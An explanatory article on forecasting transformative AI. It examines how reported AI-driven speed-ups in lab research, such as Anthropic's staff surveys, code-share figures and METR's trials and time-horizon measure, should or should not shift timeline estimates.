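# Reported Speed-ups in AI Development and Forecasts of Transformative AI

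## AI timelines and the reports that might move them

In AI forecasting, a timeline is a probability distribution over the date at which AI will reach a stated milestone. The milestone with the highest stakes is transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the economy and society as much as the industrial revolution did. Forecasters base timelines on trends in what AI models can do, estimates of how much computing power and research effort will go into new models, and a good deal of judgement. AI companies now also report that their own models help them build the next ones faster, which gives forecasters another kind of evidence to consider.

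In June 2026, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published a prominent report of this sort, *When AI builds itself*, by Marina Favaro and Jack Clark. They wrote that Anthropic's engineers now ship eight times as much code as in earlier years, and that recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design and build their own more capable successors, "could come sooner than most institutions are prepared for". Clark repeated the point to Axios for *Anthropic warns AI could soon help build its own successors*, predicting that AI progress would speed up in the coming years. A forecaster who had put even odds on transformative AI by 2040 before reading this would have to decide whether to move that date, and by how much.

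### Milestones on the way to transformative AI

Karnofsky defined transformative AI in 2016 for the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, in *Some background on our views regarding advanced artificial intelligence*, as AI that brings about a transition at least as significant as the agricultural or industrial revolution. He wanted a more inclusive term than "superintelligence" or "artificial general intelligence", so he defined it by its effects and left open which abilities would produce them. Muehlhauser (2019) acknowledged in *What Open Philanthropy means by "transformative AI"* that most people who came across the definition misunderstood it. By then, consultants were also using "transformative" to describe AI's effect on ordinary businesses, which *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence* (2019) places far below Karnofsky's threshold.

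Defining transformative AI by its effects captures what people care about, but makes it hard to forecast. No test score can show that an industrial revolution is happening, and economic statistics would show one only when it was well under way. Small changes in wording can also change forecasts a lot. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) cites a 2023 survey of AI academics in which the median date for artificial general intelligence was 2047 or 2116, depending on the definition.

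So forecasters work with nearer and narrower milestones. The most common one in arguments about AI-assisted research is the Automated Coder. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) defines it, roughly, as the point when a leading lab would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. The milestone concerns one kind of work at a handful of firms, and that work leaves records. It also comes early in the AI Futures model, before a Superhuman AI Researcher, which makes a lab's human researchers obsolete as well, and later systems at least as good as top experts at virtually every cognitive task. The definition's weakness is that it depends on a hypothetical preference. No lab has to make the choice, and a lab that had passed the milestone might keep its engineers anyway.

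Even for a milestone as narrow as full coding automation, a single date leaves out most of what a forecaster believes. In December 2025 Eli Lifland, one of the people behind the AI Futures model, gave a 10% chance of reaching it by mid-2027, 50% by mid-2032 and 90% by 2085. His forecast has since moved much earlier, but the shape of that distribution is typical. The early side is confined to a few years, and the late side is much longer because it covers every way progress might stall. News can shift the median while barely changing the late tail, or the reverse.

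### Where AI stands and how fast it moves

When transformative AI arrives depends on how far AI still has to advance and how fast it is advancing. Estimates of both rely mainly on two measures.

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, introduced the time horizon in March 2025. It pays skilled professionals to attempt a set of tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and records how long the successful attempts take. It then runs an AI model several times on each task and fits a curve relating the model's chance of success to the time the task takes a person. The model's 50% time horizon is the task length at which that chance is 50%. For example, a model with a two-hour horizon has about even odds of completing a task that takes a skilled person two hours.

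A time horizon measures a task's difficulty by how long it takes humans, not how long a model can work unsupervised, as people often assume. Models usually finish much sooner than the humans. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* compares the humans, who are new to the task, to new hires or freelance contractors, who are slower than employees who already know the project. A horizon for one kind of work also does not apply to another. In a January 2026 note on the measure's limits, one of its main authors put horizons for visual computer use at 40 to 100 times shorter than those for software, and one Claude model's horizon for making coffee in a real kitchen at about two minutes (METR, 2026).

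The Epoch Capabilities Index, or ECI, covers more ground and is harder to picture. A single benchmark, meaning a standard set of test questions or tasks, is informative only for a while: weak models all score near zero on it and strong ones all score near 100%. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI benchmarks*, got round this by joining about 40 benchmarks into one scale. They assume that each model has a single capability number and that each benchmark has a difficulty and a slope, and they look for the values that best fit the scores of some 200 models under the rule

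score = S(slope × (capability − difficulty)),

where S is an S-shaped curve that rises from chance level to 100%. Two models need not have taken the same tests, so long as other models link the tests together.

Epoch AI, the research group that maintains the index, likens it to an IQ test. It set the arbitrary scale by giving Claude 3.5 Sonnet 130 points and GPT-5 150, so a score of 160 means nothing by itself. The index is useful for anyone looking for an acceleration because differences between models' scores are meaningful, as are changes in how fast the best score rises. Anthropic keeps its own version, the AECI.

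A single score for a whole model hides differences between its skills. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra took first place on the index with 166 points, against 164 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1. On software engineering alone, Lee found in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that Claude Fable 5.1 led 167 to 164. The software engineering scores are the better guide to whether AI could automate a lab's coding. Models with high scores can still do mediocre work. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) gave six models real tasks from Epoch AI's office. None of them, including the two at the top of the index, met the standard Epoch AI sets for an employee.

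With a measure in hand, the simplest timeline is a line of arithmetic. Let H be today's time horizon, H* the horizon that a milestone requires, and d the number of months in which the horizon doubles. Then

months remaining = d × log₂(H* / H).

If H is 12 hours, METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 in early 2026, and H* is 167 hours, about a month of full-time work, the gap is 3.8 doublings. Closing it would take about 27 months at METR's long-run figure of seven months per doubling, or about 15 months at the recent pace of four months per doubling that Anthropic cites. A speed-up reported by a lab would imply a faster pace if it lasted until the gap closed.

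The starting point matters as much. METR's 95% confidence interval for that same model ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, a range of 3.6 doublings, so uncertainty about where AI stood amounted to more than a year of progress even at the faster pace. A lab can also be further along than public measurements indicate, because its staff may be using an unreleased model. Such a lab's report of a speed-up may therefore be evidence about H as well as d.

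Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, shows how quickly a forecast can become outdated. In January 2026, her median forecast for the longest time horizon at the end of the year was 24 hours, with a 20th percentile of 15 hours and an 80th of 40. By early March, METR had estimated a 12-hour horizon for Opus 4.6, and she already thought her numbers were much too conservative, although she did not take METR's estimate literally.

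The arithmetic also assumes that every doubling is equally hard, but there is evidence against this. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that thirty-minute tasks are barely harder for AI than two-minute tasks. Going from three minutes to thirty was therefore much easier than going from thirty minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold gains. Later doublings might also be easier, since a system that beat humans at tasks of every length would have no finite horizon. The METR note highlights this question as a source of disagreement, since in the AI Futures model the single parameter for how difficulty changes between doublings can move the Automated Coder from 2028 to 2050. H*, the horizon an Automated Coder needs, is also a guess, and nobody knows whether any finite value would be enough.

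### What drives progress, and the feedback loop

Labs produce progress from labour, computing power and data, but extrapolating a trend treats progress as a function of time. A claim that AI speeds up research is a claim about the labour input.

Labour in a lab is partly engineering (writing code, keeping the machines running, overseeing training) and partly research, which means choosing experiments and interpreting the results. Forecasters call skill at the second part research taste. Experiments compete for computing power, or compute, with the large training runs that produce the models themselves. Researchers need experiments because they can rarely tell whether an idea will improve a model without trying it, usually at small scale. Data, the text and practice tasks from which a model learns, gets the least attention of the inputs. The AI Futures model assumes that progress on data keeps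 pace with progress on methods, and Lifland lengthened his own forecast partly because he doubted that.

The main benefit of research is better methods, which let a lab reach the same capability with less training. Ho and colleagues estimate that the compute needed for a given capability falls about sixfold each year. Forecasters combine this gain with hardware growth in a measure called effective compute, which treats greater efficiency as extra chips. A lab that doubled its training compute in a year when its methods became six times as efficient would have twelve times the effective compute.

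The feedback loop starts when AI does some of the work of AI research. Better models write code and run experiments, which helps the lab find better methods sooner, and those methods produce models that can do more of the work. If the loop is strong enough, each improvement takes less time than the one before and the trend bends upward. In the AI Futures model, whether this happens depends largely on how quickly the AI systems' research taste improves compared with how quickly good ideas get harder to find.

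However, more labour does not provide more chips. Favaro and Clark write that running an experiment now takes almost no human time but still requires compute, and a lab with a thousand AI coders and a fixed stock of hardware will soon have them waiting to use it. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd (2026) describes a second feedback loop that loosens this limit, in which more capable models bring in more revenue, which buys more compute. This loop is slower because data centres take time to build, and shortages of chips or energy, or a loss of patience among investors, could slow AI progress while automation speeds it up.

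### From faster staff to an earlier date

A chain of inferences connects Anthropic's announcement to a date for transformative AI: staff work faster, so research goes faster, so capabilities improve faster, so milestones such as the Automated Coder arrive earlier, so AI transforms society earlier. The effect can shrink at each step, so a large speed-up in staff work may bring transformative AI forward only a little.

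Staff may be wrong about how much AI speeds up their own work. METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February 2026 risk report and concluded that Anthropic's survey of model use provided little evidence about the overall level of risk. METR's reasons included the sample size, the framing of the survey, and earlier METR research in which people had struggled to give calibrated answers to similar questions. Even if staff are right, the parts of the work that have not sped up can limit the overall gain. At Anthropic, human code review became a bottleneck once models were writing so much of the code. Faster research may then run short of compute for experiments.

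Measured capability might also rise in areas that do little to bring the next milestone closer. In November 2026, METR's researchers added longer and more open-ended tasks to their suite. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that, when asked to design new evaluations of AI, the models produced none that METR's staff considered useful. This failure matters more for a Superhuman AI Researcher than for an Automated Coder, because designing a worthwhile test requires taste. On the last step, Favaro and Clark themselves expect society to lag behind progress in the laboratory. They point out that more intelligence cannot reveal what a drug does over decades of use or bring an election forward.

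How much a reported speed-up should change a forecast also depends on what the forecast already assumed. The AI Futures model has included the automation of research from the start, so forecasters who use it already expect labs to report speed-ups, and should update only when one is larger or earlier than the model predicted. The same report should lead to a bigger update for forecasters who only extended a straight line.

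Outsiders can examine evidence on the later links, since anyone can test a released model and economic statistics are public. Evidence on the first two links comes almost entirely from the labs, which hold the surveys, code and experiment records and decide what to publish. Outside access has only partly changed this. METR's staff saw confidential material for *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, on the ground that it could help other developers move faster. METR could share its main conclusions freely. Five days after it did so, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) brought their forecasts forward sharply in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, predicting a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027, and named the METR assessment as the biggest single reason.

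## What a claimed speed-up measures

Labs tend to report a speed-up as a single number, but the same number can describe several quantities with very different consequences for a forecast. In April 2026, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt discussed a survey in which Anthropic's staff reported a fourfold productivity gain from Claude Mythos Preview, a model the company had not released to the public. He wrote in Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* that if the claim were true in one particular sense, he would move his median for the Automated Coder from four years away to about 1.3 years. He thought it very unlikely to be true in that sense and guessed, with low confidence, that the real multiplier was 1.55.

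### Seven meanings of "more productive"

Greenblatt meant serial researcher uplift, which he calls serial labour acceleration. Suppose a company could make all its employees work X times as fast at everything, including meetings and thinking, but only if they gave up AI. The uplift is the value of X at which the company would be as productive as it is now with AI.

Parallel uplift compares AI with having more staff instead of faster staff. The company would have X times as many employees, all without AI, and the new employees would have the same mix of skills as the current ones and know the company just as well. The uplift is again the value of X at which the company would be indifferent.

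Acceleration of current work, a simpler measure, is how many times longer last week's work would have taken without AI, even if people would have skipped some of it.

People measure the fraction of work done by AI in several ways, and the most familiar is the share of lines of code. Greenblatt points out that even the concept is unclear, because people may spend a lot of time learning enough about a problem to tell an AI what to do.

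Greenblatt lists those four, and arguments about AI research use three more. Coding uplift is how many times faster software is written with AI. Algorithmic speed-up is how many times faster a lab improves its methods. Overall speed-up is how many times faster model capabilities improve, from both better methods and growth in computing power. A timeline depends most directly on the overall speed-up.

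A company should prefer staff who work four times as fast to four times as many staff. One person working four times as fast can do the tasks of four people one after another. Four people working at normal speed cannot keep up with that person when each step depends on the last, such as when one experiment's result determines which to run next. They also have to keep one another informed. A lab will therefore report a larger number if it expresses the same AI help as extra staff rather than extra speed. Running many AI agents in parallel has some of the same drawbacks as hiring.

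Time savings can also exaggerate the gain, because people choose which tasks they use AI for. Early in 2026 METR analysed 5,305 transcripts from seven of its technical staff using Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool. A language model estimated how long an experienced engineer would have needed for each task without AI, and METR divided that by the time its staff had spent. The ratio ranged from about 1.5 for one person to about 13 for another.

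METR treats these ratios as soft upper bounds on the true gain in productivity. Its staff use AI where they expect it to help, so the transcripts leave out the rest of their day. They also specialise, and would have done much of the work faster than the generic engineer in the estimate. Some of the tasks were worth doing only because AI had made them quick. For one staff member whose code changes METR checked, such tasks made up about 47% of the estimated time without AI. For example, a tool that would take 20 hours to write by hand but takes half an hour with AI is worth writing if it is worth just over half an hour of someone's time. It then counts as a fortyfold saving, though the company may have gained almost nothing.

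### One team's week

An invented example shows how much these quantities can differ. Five researchers using AI work a total of 200 hours in a week, as follows.

| Activity | Hours spent | Times longer without AI | Hours without AI | Worth, in hours without AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code the team needed anyway | 40 | 2.5 | 100 | 100 |
| Extra tools and clean-up | 10 | 20 | 200 | 20 |
| Running experiments | 30 | 2 | 60 | 60 |
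| Analysing results | 20 | 2 | 40 | 40 |
| Choosing and designing experiments | 45 | 1 | 45 | 45 |
| Meetings and management | 55 | 1 | 55 | 55 |
| Total | 200 | | 500 | 320 |

The last two columns differ only for the extra tools and clean-up. Doing that work by hand would take 200 hours, but the team would give up no more than 20 hours of its other work to get it done.

The team spent 50 hours on coding that would have taken 300 without AI, so the coding uplift is 6. Across all the activities in which the team used AI, 100 hours replaced 400, and a researcher who thought only of those tasks could honestly report a fourfold speed-up. The whole week's work took 200 hours and would have taken 500 without AI, so the acceleration of current work is 2.5. METR does the same calculation for one researcher's day, made up of four hours of coding that would have taken 16 without AI and four hours of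 meetings that AI did not shorten. The day's eight hours of work would have taken 20 without AI, so the acceleration is again 2.5.

Serial researcher uplift is based on the 320 hours that the week's output was worth. Without AI, the team could have produced equal value by working 1.6 times as fast, since it would then have skipped most of the extra tools. Converting this to parallel uplift requires an assumption about how well the work divides. If N times the staff were worth √N times the speed, so that quadrupling the staff only doubled the speed, the team would need 1.6², or about 2.6, times its staff, which is 13 people instead of five.

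The fraction of work done by AI depends on the unit. For example, AI might have written 90% of the lines a team merged into its shared code, while the team spent 200 hours on work that would have taken 500 without AI, a 60% saving in labour.

If the whole lab resembled this team, a serial uplift of 1.6 would make algorithmic progress about 1.3 times as fast and overall AI progress about 1.2 times as fast, using Greenblatt's rough conversion. The conversion holds the compute for experiments fixed and attributes a third of progress to larger training runs.

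| Quantity | Value for the same week |
|---|---|
| Share of merged lines written by AI | 90% |
| Share of labour saved | 60% |
| Coding uplift | 6× |
| Time saving on tasks done with AI | 4× |
| Parallel uplift | 2.6× |
| Acceleration of current work | 2.5× |
| Serial researcher uplift | 1.6× |
| Algorithmic speed-up | 1.3× |
| Overall speed-up | 1.2× |

The sixfold and 20% figures are both correct, so a press release could use the first and a sceptic the second. The serial figure is the most useful for forecasting labour's contribution, but it depends on the column that is hardest to fill in. If the team had valued its extra tools at the full 200 hours, its serial uplift would have been 2.5.

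The hours people spend are easier to record. In *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) recommend that companies record how researchers divide their time, survey staff, and track headcount and the distribution of compute. They argue for using these measures together because no single one tracks automation perfectly.

### What a share of code counts

Labs most readily publish figures for the share of their code that AI writes. Anthropic reported that, as of May 2026, Claude had written more than 80% of the code the company merged, up from low single digits before Claude Code came out in February 2025. The company's leaders have put the share at 90% or more.

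The leaders' estimate includes scripts and experimental code, much of which never reaches the main codebase, while the lower figure covers only lines that Anthropic merged to production and could attribute to Claude. The lower figure is conservative because the attribution system misses some of Claude's work and the remaining lines include files that other software generated. People therefore typed less than a fifth of the merged lines.

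Google's most recent figure is 75% of new code, which its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, gave in April 2026. According to EconoTimes' *Google Says AI Generated 75% of Its New Code* (2026), the share was 50% the previous autumn, and it counts code that AI generated and engineers then approved. Google may not define "new code" the way Anthropic defines merged code, so the gap between Google's 75% and Anthropic's 80% is weak evidence of which company has automated more. OpenAI does not appear to have published a comparable share.

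Surveys of the wider industry use even looser definitions. The software company Sonar asked 1,149 technology professionals about the code they contributed in 2025, and on average they estimated that AI had generated or "significantly assisted" 42% of it. A programmer who wrote a function and had AI correct it could count that function toward Sonar's figure, but probably not toward Google's.

A small change in what counts as code can double the speed-up calculated from the share that AI writes. The calculation assumes that people now write only the rest, at their old pace. If AI writes a share s of the code, output then rises by a factor of 1 / (1 − s). Anthropic's 80% would then mean a fivefold speed-up and its leaders' 90% a tenfold one, although both figures describe the same company at about the same time.

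The assumption behind the formula is also wrong. Suppose a programmer writes 100 lines a day by hand, then has an AI add 900 lines of tools that nobody much needs. AI now writes 90% of the code, but the important work goes no faster. The formula can also understate a speed-up, because AI can save days of work while adding almost no lines of code. Anthropic describes an engineer who asked Claude to find out why an upgrade was crashing tens of thousands of training jobs. Claude took about two hours to trace the fault to a single debugging flag, work that would normally take two to three days.

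Lines of code vary in difficulty even within one person's work. METR compared the number of lines one staff member committed each day with the estimated time that day's tasks would have taken without AI, and the line count explained only about 46% of the variation in the estimates. The formula also leaves out time spent specifying and checking code, and all research that involves no coding.

Code shares show that staff have handed most of the typing to AI, and a rise from a few per cent to more than 80% in about 15 months is strong evidence that the models became much more useful. Code shares become less informative as they approach 100%, because they have little room left to rise however much the models improve. Google seems to have reached this point. *Pichai diz que medir o código escrito por IA já não faz* (Fraga, 2026) reported in October that Pichai no longer considered the percentage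 relevant, and that Google now tracked productivity and quality.

That same month, Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) found "no significant end-to-end acceleration" of the company's AI research and development. It found that some components were becoming automated while humans remained involved. Under the formula above, Google's 75% would have meant a fourfold speed-up.

In late November, however, Google DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the lab's growing capabilities. The two statements are hard to compare because neither included a multiplier. The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026) describes the approach as AI systems helping scientists to design, train and debug their successors, which is much less than building them alone. Such help could matter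 a good deal to particular models without producing an acceleration that Google's safety assessors would call significant. Development may also have sped up between the two statements.

### Questions to ask of a multiplier

Greenblatt's definitions use a baseline of no AI, or only the AI of 2020, which is sensible for measuring how much AI contributes. That baseline is wrong for extending last year's trend, because AI was already speeding up work last year. If serial uplift was 1.4 a year ago and is 1.6 now, AI has made labour about 14% more effective than it was a year ago. Adding the full 60% to the trend would count most of the gain twice.

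The range of tasks matters just as much. Anthropic's fourfold survey result, for example, refers to the kinds of projects that staff would have worked on anyway. That wording should exclude some optional tools and clean-up, but it is unclear whether staff accounted for their meetings and planning.

A reported speed-up also depends on whose work was measured. The METR employee with the largest time saving ran more than two main agents at once on average, while colleagues averaged between 1 and 1.5, so a figure for the heaviest users may not hold for a whole company.

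Finally, a multiplier may refer to speed or value. In the invented week, the team coded six times as fast, but its 50 hours of coding produced only 120 hours' worth of results, a gain of 2.4 times. A lab can estimate speed from its logs, but to estimate value it has to ask staff what they would have given up to get the same results. Greenblatt would rather hear from employees who understand the definitions and have thought about AI forecasting than from an unbiased sample. These employees would be less likely to confuse the quantities, but they may be more likely than their colleagues to expect a large speed-up.

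## What staff report and what trials find

Anthropic surveyed its technical staff about Claude in August 2025. Since then it has included shorter surveys in several of its system cards, which are its reports on the abilities and risks of new models. The productivity gain that staff report has grown from about 50% to about fourfold. Over roughly the same period, METR ran two randomised trials with software developers and measured first a slowdown and then a modest speed-up.

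### Anthropic's surveys

Anthropic (2025) surveyed 132 of its engineers and researchers for *How AI is transforming work at Anthropic*, when Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 were its most capable models. On average, respondents said they used Claude in 59% of their daily work and were 50% more productive because of it. Their estimates for a year earlier averaged 28% and 20%. About one in seven said Claude had more than doubled their productivity.

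Respondents reported spending slightly less time on almost every kind of task and producing considerably more. They reported the smallest gains in design and planning. Some spent much longer on tasks when they used Claude, usually because they had to debug or understand its code. More than half said they could fully hand over at most 20% of their work.

Anthropic ran its next two surveys mainly to judge whether a new model could replace a junior researcher. In late 2025 it had 18 staff members, most of them among its 30 heaviest users of Claude Code, spend over two hours testing Claude Opus 4.5 on their own work. In February 2026 it surveyed 16 people about Claude Opus 4.6, deliberately including some in infrastructure and maintenance roles. Anthropic published the fourfold figure that spring with the system card for Claude Mythos Preview. METR describes the survey behind it as a Slack poll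 of 130 people.

The table gives every result as a multiple, so a gain of 100% appears as 2×.

| Survey | Who answered | Reported productivity |
|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | 132 staff from across the company | 1.5× (average) |
| Opus 4.5, late 2025 | 18 staff, mostly heavy users | 2× (median), 3.2× (mean) |
| Opus 4.6, February 2026 | 16 staff in a wider range of roles | 2× (median), 2.5× (mean) |
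| Mythos Preview, spring 2026 | 130 staff | about 4× (geometric mean) |

A few people's answers can change the averages in the small surveys a lot. Estimates for Opus 4.6 ranged from 30% to 700%, and a single answer of 700% accounts for about 44 points of the 152% mean. For Mythos Preview, Anthropic used the geometric mean (the nth root of the product of n answers), which very high answers raise less.

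Staff who reported a fourfold gain did not necessarily think the model could do their jobs. In a separate survey of 18 people, one thought Mythos Preview could already replace an entry-level researcher or engineer. Four more gave it an even chance of doing so after three months of work on the software around it. *Opus 4.7 Part 1*, a commentary on a later system card, describes an extended staff survey in which respondents were almost evenly split on whether Mythos Preview could manage ambiguous, week-long tasks.

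Anthropic wrote that readers should take the 2025 self-reports "with a grain of salt". In the Mythos Preview card it took the fourfold figure seriously, but added that faster work on individual tasks does not speed up research by the same factor. It also reported that, in the early weeks of internal use, staff credited the model with several major research contributions. When Anthropic followed up, each contribution was real but smaller than staff had first thought, or of a different kind. In some cases the model had reliably carried out an approach that a person had specified.

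By July 2026 Anthropic was describing the gain in words, so forecasters have no July figure to compare with the earlier ones. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 refers to a "meaningful acceleration" of the company's work, concentrated in engineering and short of a sustained doubling in its overall pace of progress. Anthropic bases this on productivity estimates and on records of usage and output, most of which it keeps private for competitive reasons.

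### METR's randomised trials

A trial can measure how long work takes instead of relying on people's estimates. From February to June 2025, METR studied 16 experienced open-source developers. The developers listed 246 tasks they planned to do on their own projects, and METR randomly decided whether they could use AI on each one. Because the assignment was random, METR could attribute a difference in average time between the two groups of tasks to the AI tools.

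The developers took 19% longer when they could use AI, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39% longer. METR reports that they overestimated AI's time savings by 40 percentage points on average, so they thought it had saved them about a fifth of their time. METR knows of no other study that has collected both estimates and measurements of the same quantity from the same people.

The slowdown finding is now dated. The developers were using early-2025 tools on large projects that they already knew well. Anthropic points out that its own staff tend to do that kind of work themselves, and may have become better at choosing what to delegate. The gap between what the developers believed and what the trial measured is harder to dismiss, because they had recorded their time on each task, with and without AI, and still thought that AI had sped them up.

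METR (2026) started a second trial in August 2025 and reported on it the following February. The trial had 57 developers, 10 of them from the first trial, and more than 800 tasks. When they could use AI, the returning developers took 18% less time, a speed-up of about 22%, and the new ones took 4% less, a speed-up of about 4%. Both confidence intervals include no effect, running from 38% less time to 9% more for the returning developers and from 15% less to 9% more for the new ones.

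METR thinks the true gain was probably larger, because the developers with the most to gain were the least willing to take part. Anyone who joined had to do about half of their tasks without AI, and a growing share of developers refused. Between 30% and 50% of those METR surveyed said they had kept some tasks out of the trial because they did not want to do them without AI. One avoided any task that would take two hours with AI but 20 without it. Some developers failed to finish tasks once they learned they could not use AI, and one completed none of them. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, so developers gave up less money by refusing to take part.

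Suppose a developer has ten tasks that would each take four hours without AI. AI cuts seven of them to 3.6 hours each and the other three to 0.8 hours each, saving 31% of the total time. If the developer keeps those three out of the trial, METR measures only a 10% saving.

The bias runs in this direction only if developers can tell which tasks AI will speed up most. The first trial gives some reason to doubt that they can, since its participants misjudged AI's average effect. But people can misjudge an average and still know which of their tasks suit AI, and few would mistake a two-hour job for a twenty-hour one. METR concluded that developers were probably gaining more from AI in early 2026 than a year before, but that its data were only very weak evidence of how much more.

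### METR's survey and its staff's transcripts

Between February and April 2026, METR surveyed 349 technical workers, including engineers, researchers, academics and company founders. It asked how much faster AI made them, and the median answer was 3×. It also asked about the value of their work in three ways: how long equally valuable work would have taken without AI, how many copies of themselves working without AI their team would need to replace them, and what fraction of the value they would have produced without AI. The medians for these were between 1.4× and 2×.

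METR expected answers about speed to be higher, because they count in full the optional work that AI has made quick. It was more surprising that respondents gave different answers to the first and third value questions, which should have matched. METR's more careful wording lowered the figure but still left a substantial range, from a 40% gain per worker (1.4×) to a 100% gain (2×).

METR's staff reported lower gains in value than any other group. METR weakly favours the explanation that they know about the 2025 trial and have adjusted their estimates to be more accurate. Alternatively, they may have overcorrected, or their work may suit AI less well. Seven respondents gave at least two value estimates of tenfold or more. METR found public work by two of them and was confident that both had overstated their gains.

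The survey also asked what share of their salary respondents would give up to keep AI tools for a month. The median answer was 29%. This is broadly consistent with a large perceived gain, but METR considers it weak evidence because the question was hypothetical and employers receive much of the value that AI adds to an employee's work.

METR calculated time savings of 1.5 to 13 times from seven staff members' transcripts, but this method also has weaknesses. METR counted a person as working only in ten-minute windows in which they typed a message, so it may have missed time they spent reading the results. It checked the language model's estimates of how long the work would have taken without AI against 34 human estimates. The model's estimates were usually within a factor of two or three of the human ones, but most were longer. When several of the staff estimated their own savings for a few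 days, every estimate was lower than the figure from the transcripts, so estimates from transcripts can overstate a gain more than self-reports do.

### Why the figures disagree

Timing explains part of the gap between surveys and trials. METR notes that most of the relevant experiments took place in 2024 or earlier, and most of the surveys in 2025 or later, when the tools were much better. But surveys and trials from the same months would differ even if everyone estimated their own gain perfectly, because surveys tend to attract enthusiasts, whereas METR's second trial drove them away.

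Anthropic got 68 of its 132 survey responses in August 2025 by posting in Slack channels, and the other 64 by messaging 207 people across 20 teams. It acknowledges that staff with strong opinions about Claude, good or bad, were probably more likely to answer. Respondents also gave their names and were assessing their employer's product, which may have made their answers more positive. METR also used a convenience sample, and about 2% of the people it emailed responded.

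Respondents asked about "productivity" have to decide for themselves what to estimate. METR guesses that Anthropic's staff estimate how long their current tasks would have taken without AI. That includes tasks they would never have done by hand. In August 2025, Anthropic's staff said such tasks made up 27% of their work with Claude, or about a sixth of all their work. These tasks included data dashboards, documentation and small repairs to code. A respondent who counts a dashboard as a week saved will report a much larger gain than a colleague who estimates what the company would have lost without the dashboard.

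The time a task takes is hard to measure when people run several agents at once. A developer in METR's second trial might start an agent on one task and work on something unrelated until it finished. The measured gain from AI can range from none, if the developer counts the whole wait toward the first task, to enormous, if the developer counts only the minutes spent giving instructions. METR's first trial had developers complete tasks one at a time, which excluded any benefit from running agents in parallel. That benefit may be smaller than it looks, because some of the extra tasks may be worth little.

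Staff can also understate what AI does. In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic relied on the 16-person survey to argue that Opus 4.6 could not replace an entry-level researcher, even with three months of improvements to the tools around it. In May, METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) criticised how Anthropic had asked that question. The lowest available answer was a chance of less than 50%, so someone who thought replacement almost impossible had to choose the same option as someone who put it at 49%. Staff could also see from the survey's title and opening line that Anthropic would use their answers to decide whether the model had reached a particular level of risk, and the key question was in a table about capabilities "we don't expect to see".

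Eleven of the 16 participants chose the lowest option. Anthropic then contacted only the other five, whose answers implied a more capable model. METR thought staff might feel more pressure in a conversation than in a survey. The risk report said afterwards that none of the participants believed the model met the threshold. METR found that Anthropic had counted one missing response as a no.

METR accepted Anthropic's conclusion about the risk based on other evidence, including its own tests of Opus 4.6. The wording problems it criticized affect the question about replacing researchers, and would make the model look weaker. Its doubts about whether staff can judge AI's effect on their work apply equally to the productivity estimates, which came from the same 16 people.

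### Whether a constant bias cancels out

Even if staff always exaggerate, the trend in their answers might be accurate. Let T be the true productivity multiple at the time of a survey and R the multiple that staff report, and suppose that R = b × T, where the bias b never changes. Comparing two surveys then removes the bias:

R₂ / R₁ = T₂ / T₁.

Staff reported a speed-up of 1.5× in August 2025 and about 4× the following spring. If their reports were off by the same factor both times, the true speed-up would have grown about 2.7 times in well under a year. A forecaster who uses the survey trend to estimate when the Automated Coder will arrive needs some version of this argument.

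If staff exaggerate by a constant factor, it is unclear which quantity that factor applies to. Greenblatt guessed 1.55× for Mythos Preview, which would make the reported 4× too high by a factor of 2.6. Dividing the August 2025 figure by the same factor gives 0.58×, which would mean that Claude cut staff productivity by more than 40%. That is hard to reconcile with how readily staff adopted it.

Staff might instead exaggerate only the gain, the part of the multiple above 1. If Greenblatt's guess is right, they reported a gain of 300% when the true gain was 55%, overstating it by a factor of about 5.5. Dividing the 50% gain reported in August 2025 by the same factor gives 9%. The true multiple would then have grown from 1.09× to 1.55×, or about 1.4 times. Both calculations assume a constant bias, but the earlier one implies almost twice as much growth.

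Anthropic also changed its surveys too much for any constant to hold across them. The mean reported gain fell from 220% for Opus 4.5 to 152% for Opus 4.6, which Anthropic attributes to no longer surveying mainly its heaviest users. Such a change of respondents can hide a real improvement between two models, exaggerate one, or make one appear where there was none.

The baseline also changed. In August 2025 staff estimated their gain from using Claude, and may or may not have imagined going without other AI tools too. For Mythos Preview they compared their work with having no AI at all, which gets harder each year as people forget how long tasks took by hand and get out of practice. The new baseline could have raised the estimates, but the switch to a geometric mean made the increase from 2.5× for Opus 4.6 to 4× for Mythos Preview look smaller, because a geometric mean is never higher than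 an ordinary mean of the same answers.

Better models could increase the bias even if Anthropic asked the same people the same question every time. As optional work takes less effort, people do more of it, and respondents who think about speed will overstate the value by more. Running more agents has a similar effect. But staff who read about trials like METR's may become more cautious, as METR's own staff seem to have done.

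Anthropic's usage records give some support to its staff's claim that Claude was becoming more useful. From February to August 2025, the longest run of actions that Claude Code took without human input rose from an average of about 10 per transcript to 21. The average number of user messages fell from 6.2 to 4.1, while the estimated difficulty of the tasks increased. These figures don't depend on staff guessing how long work would have taken without AI, but they cannot show whether staff productivity rose by a quarter or by much more.

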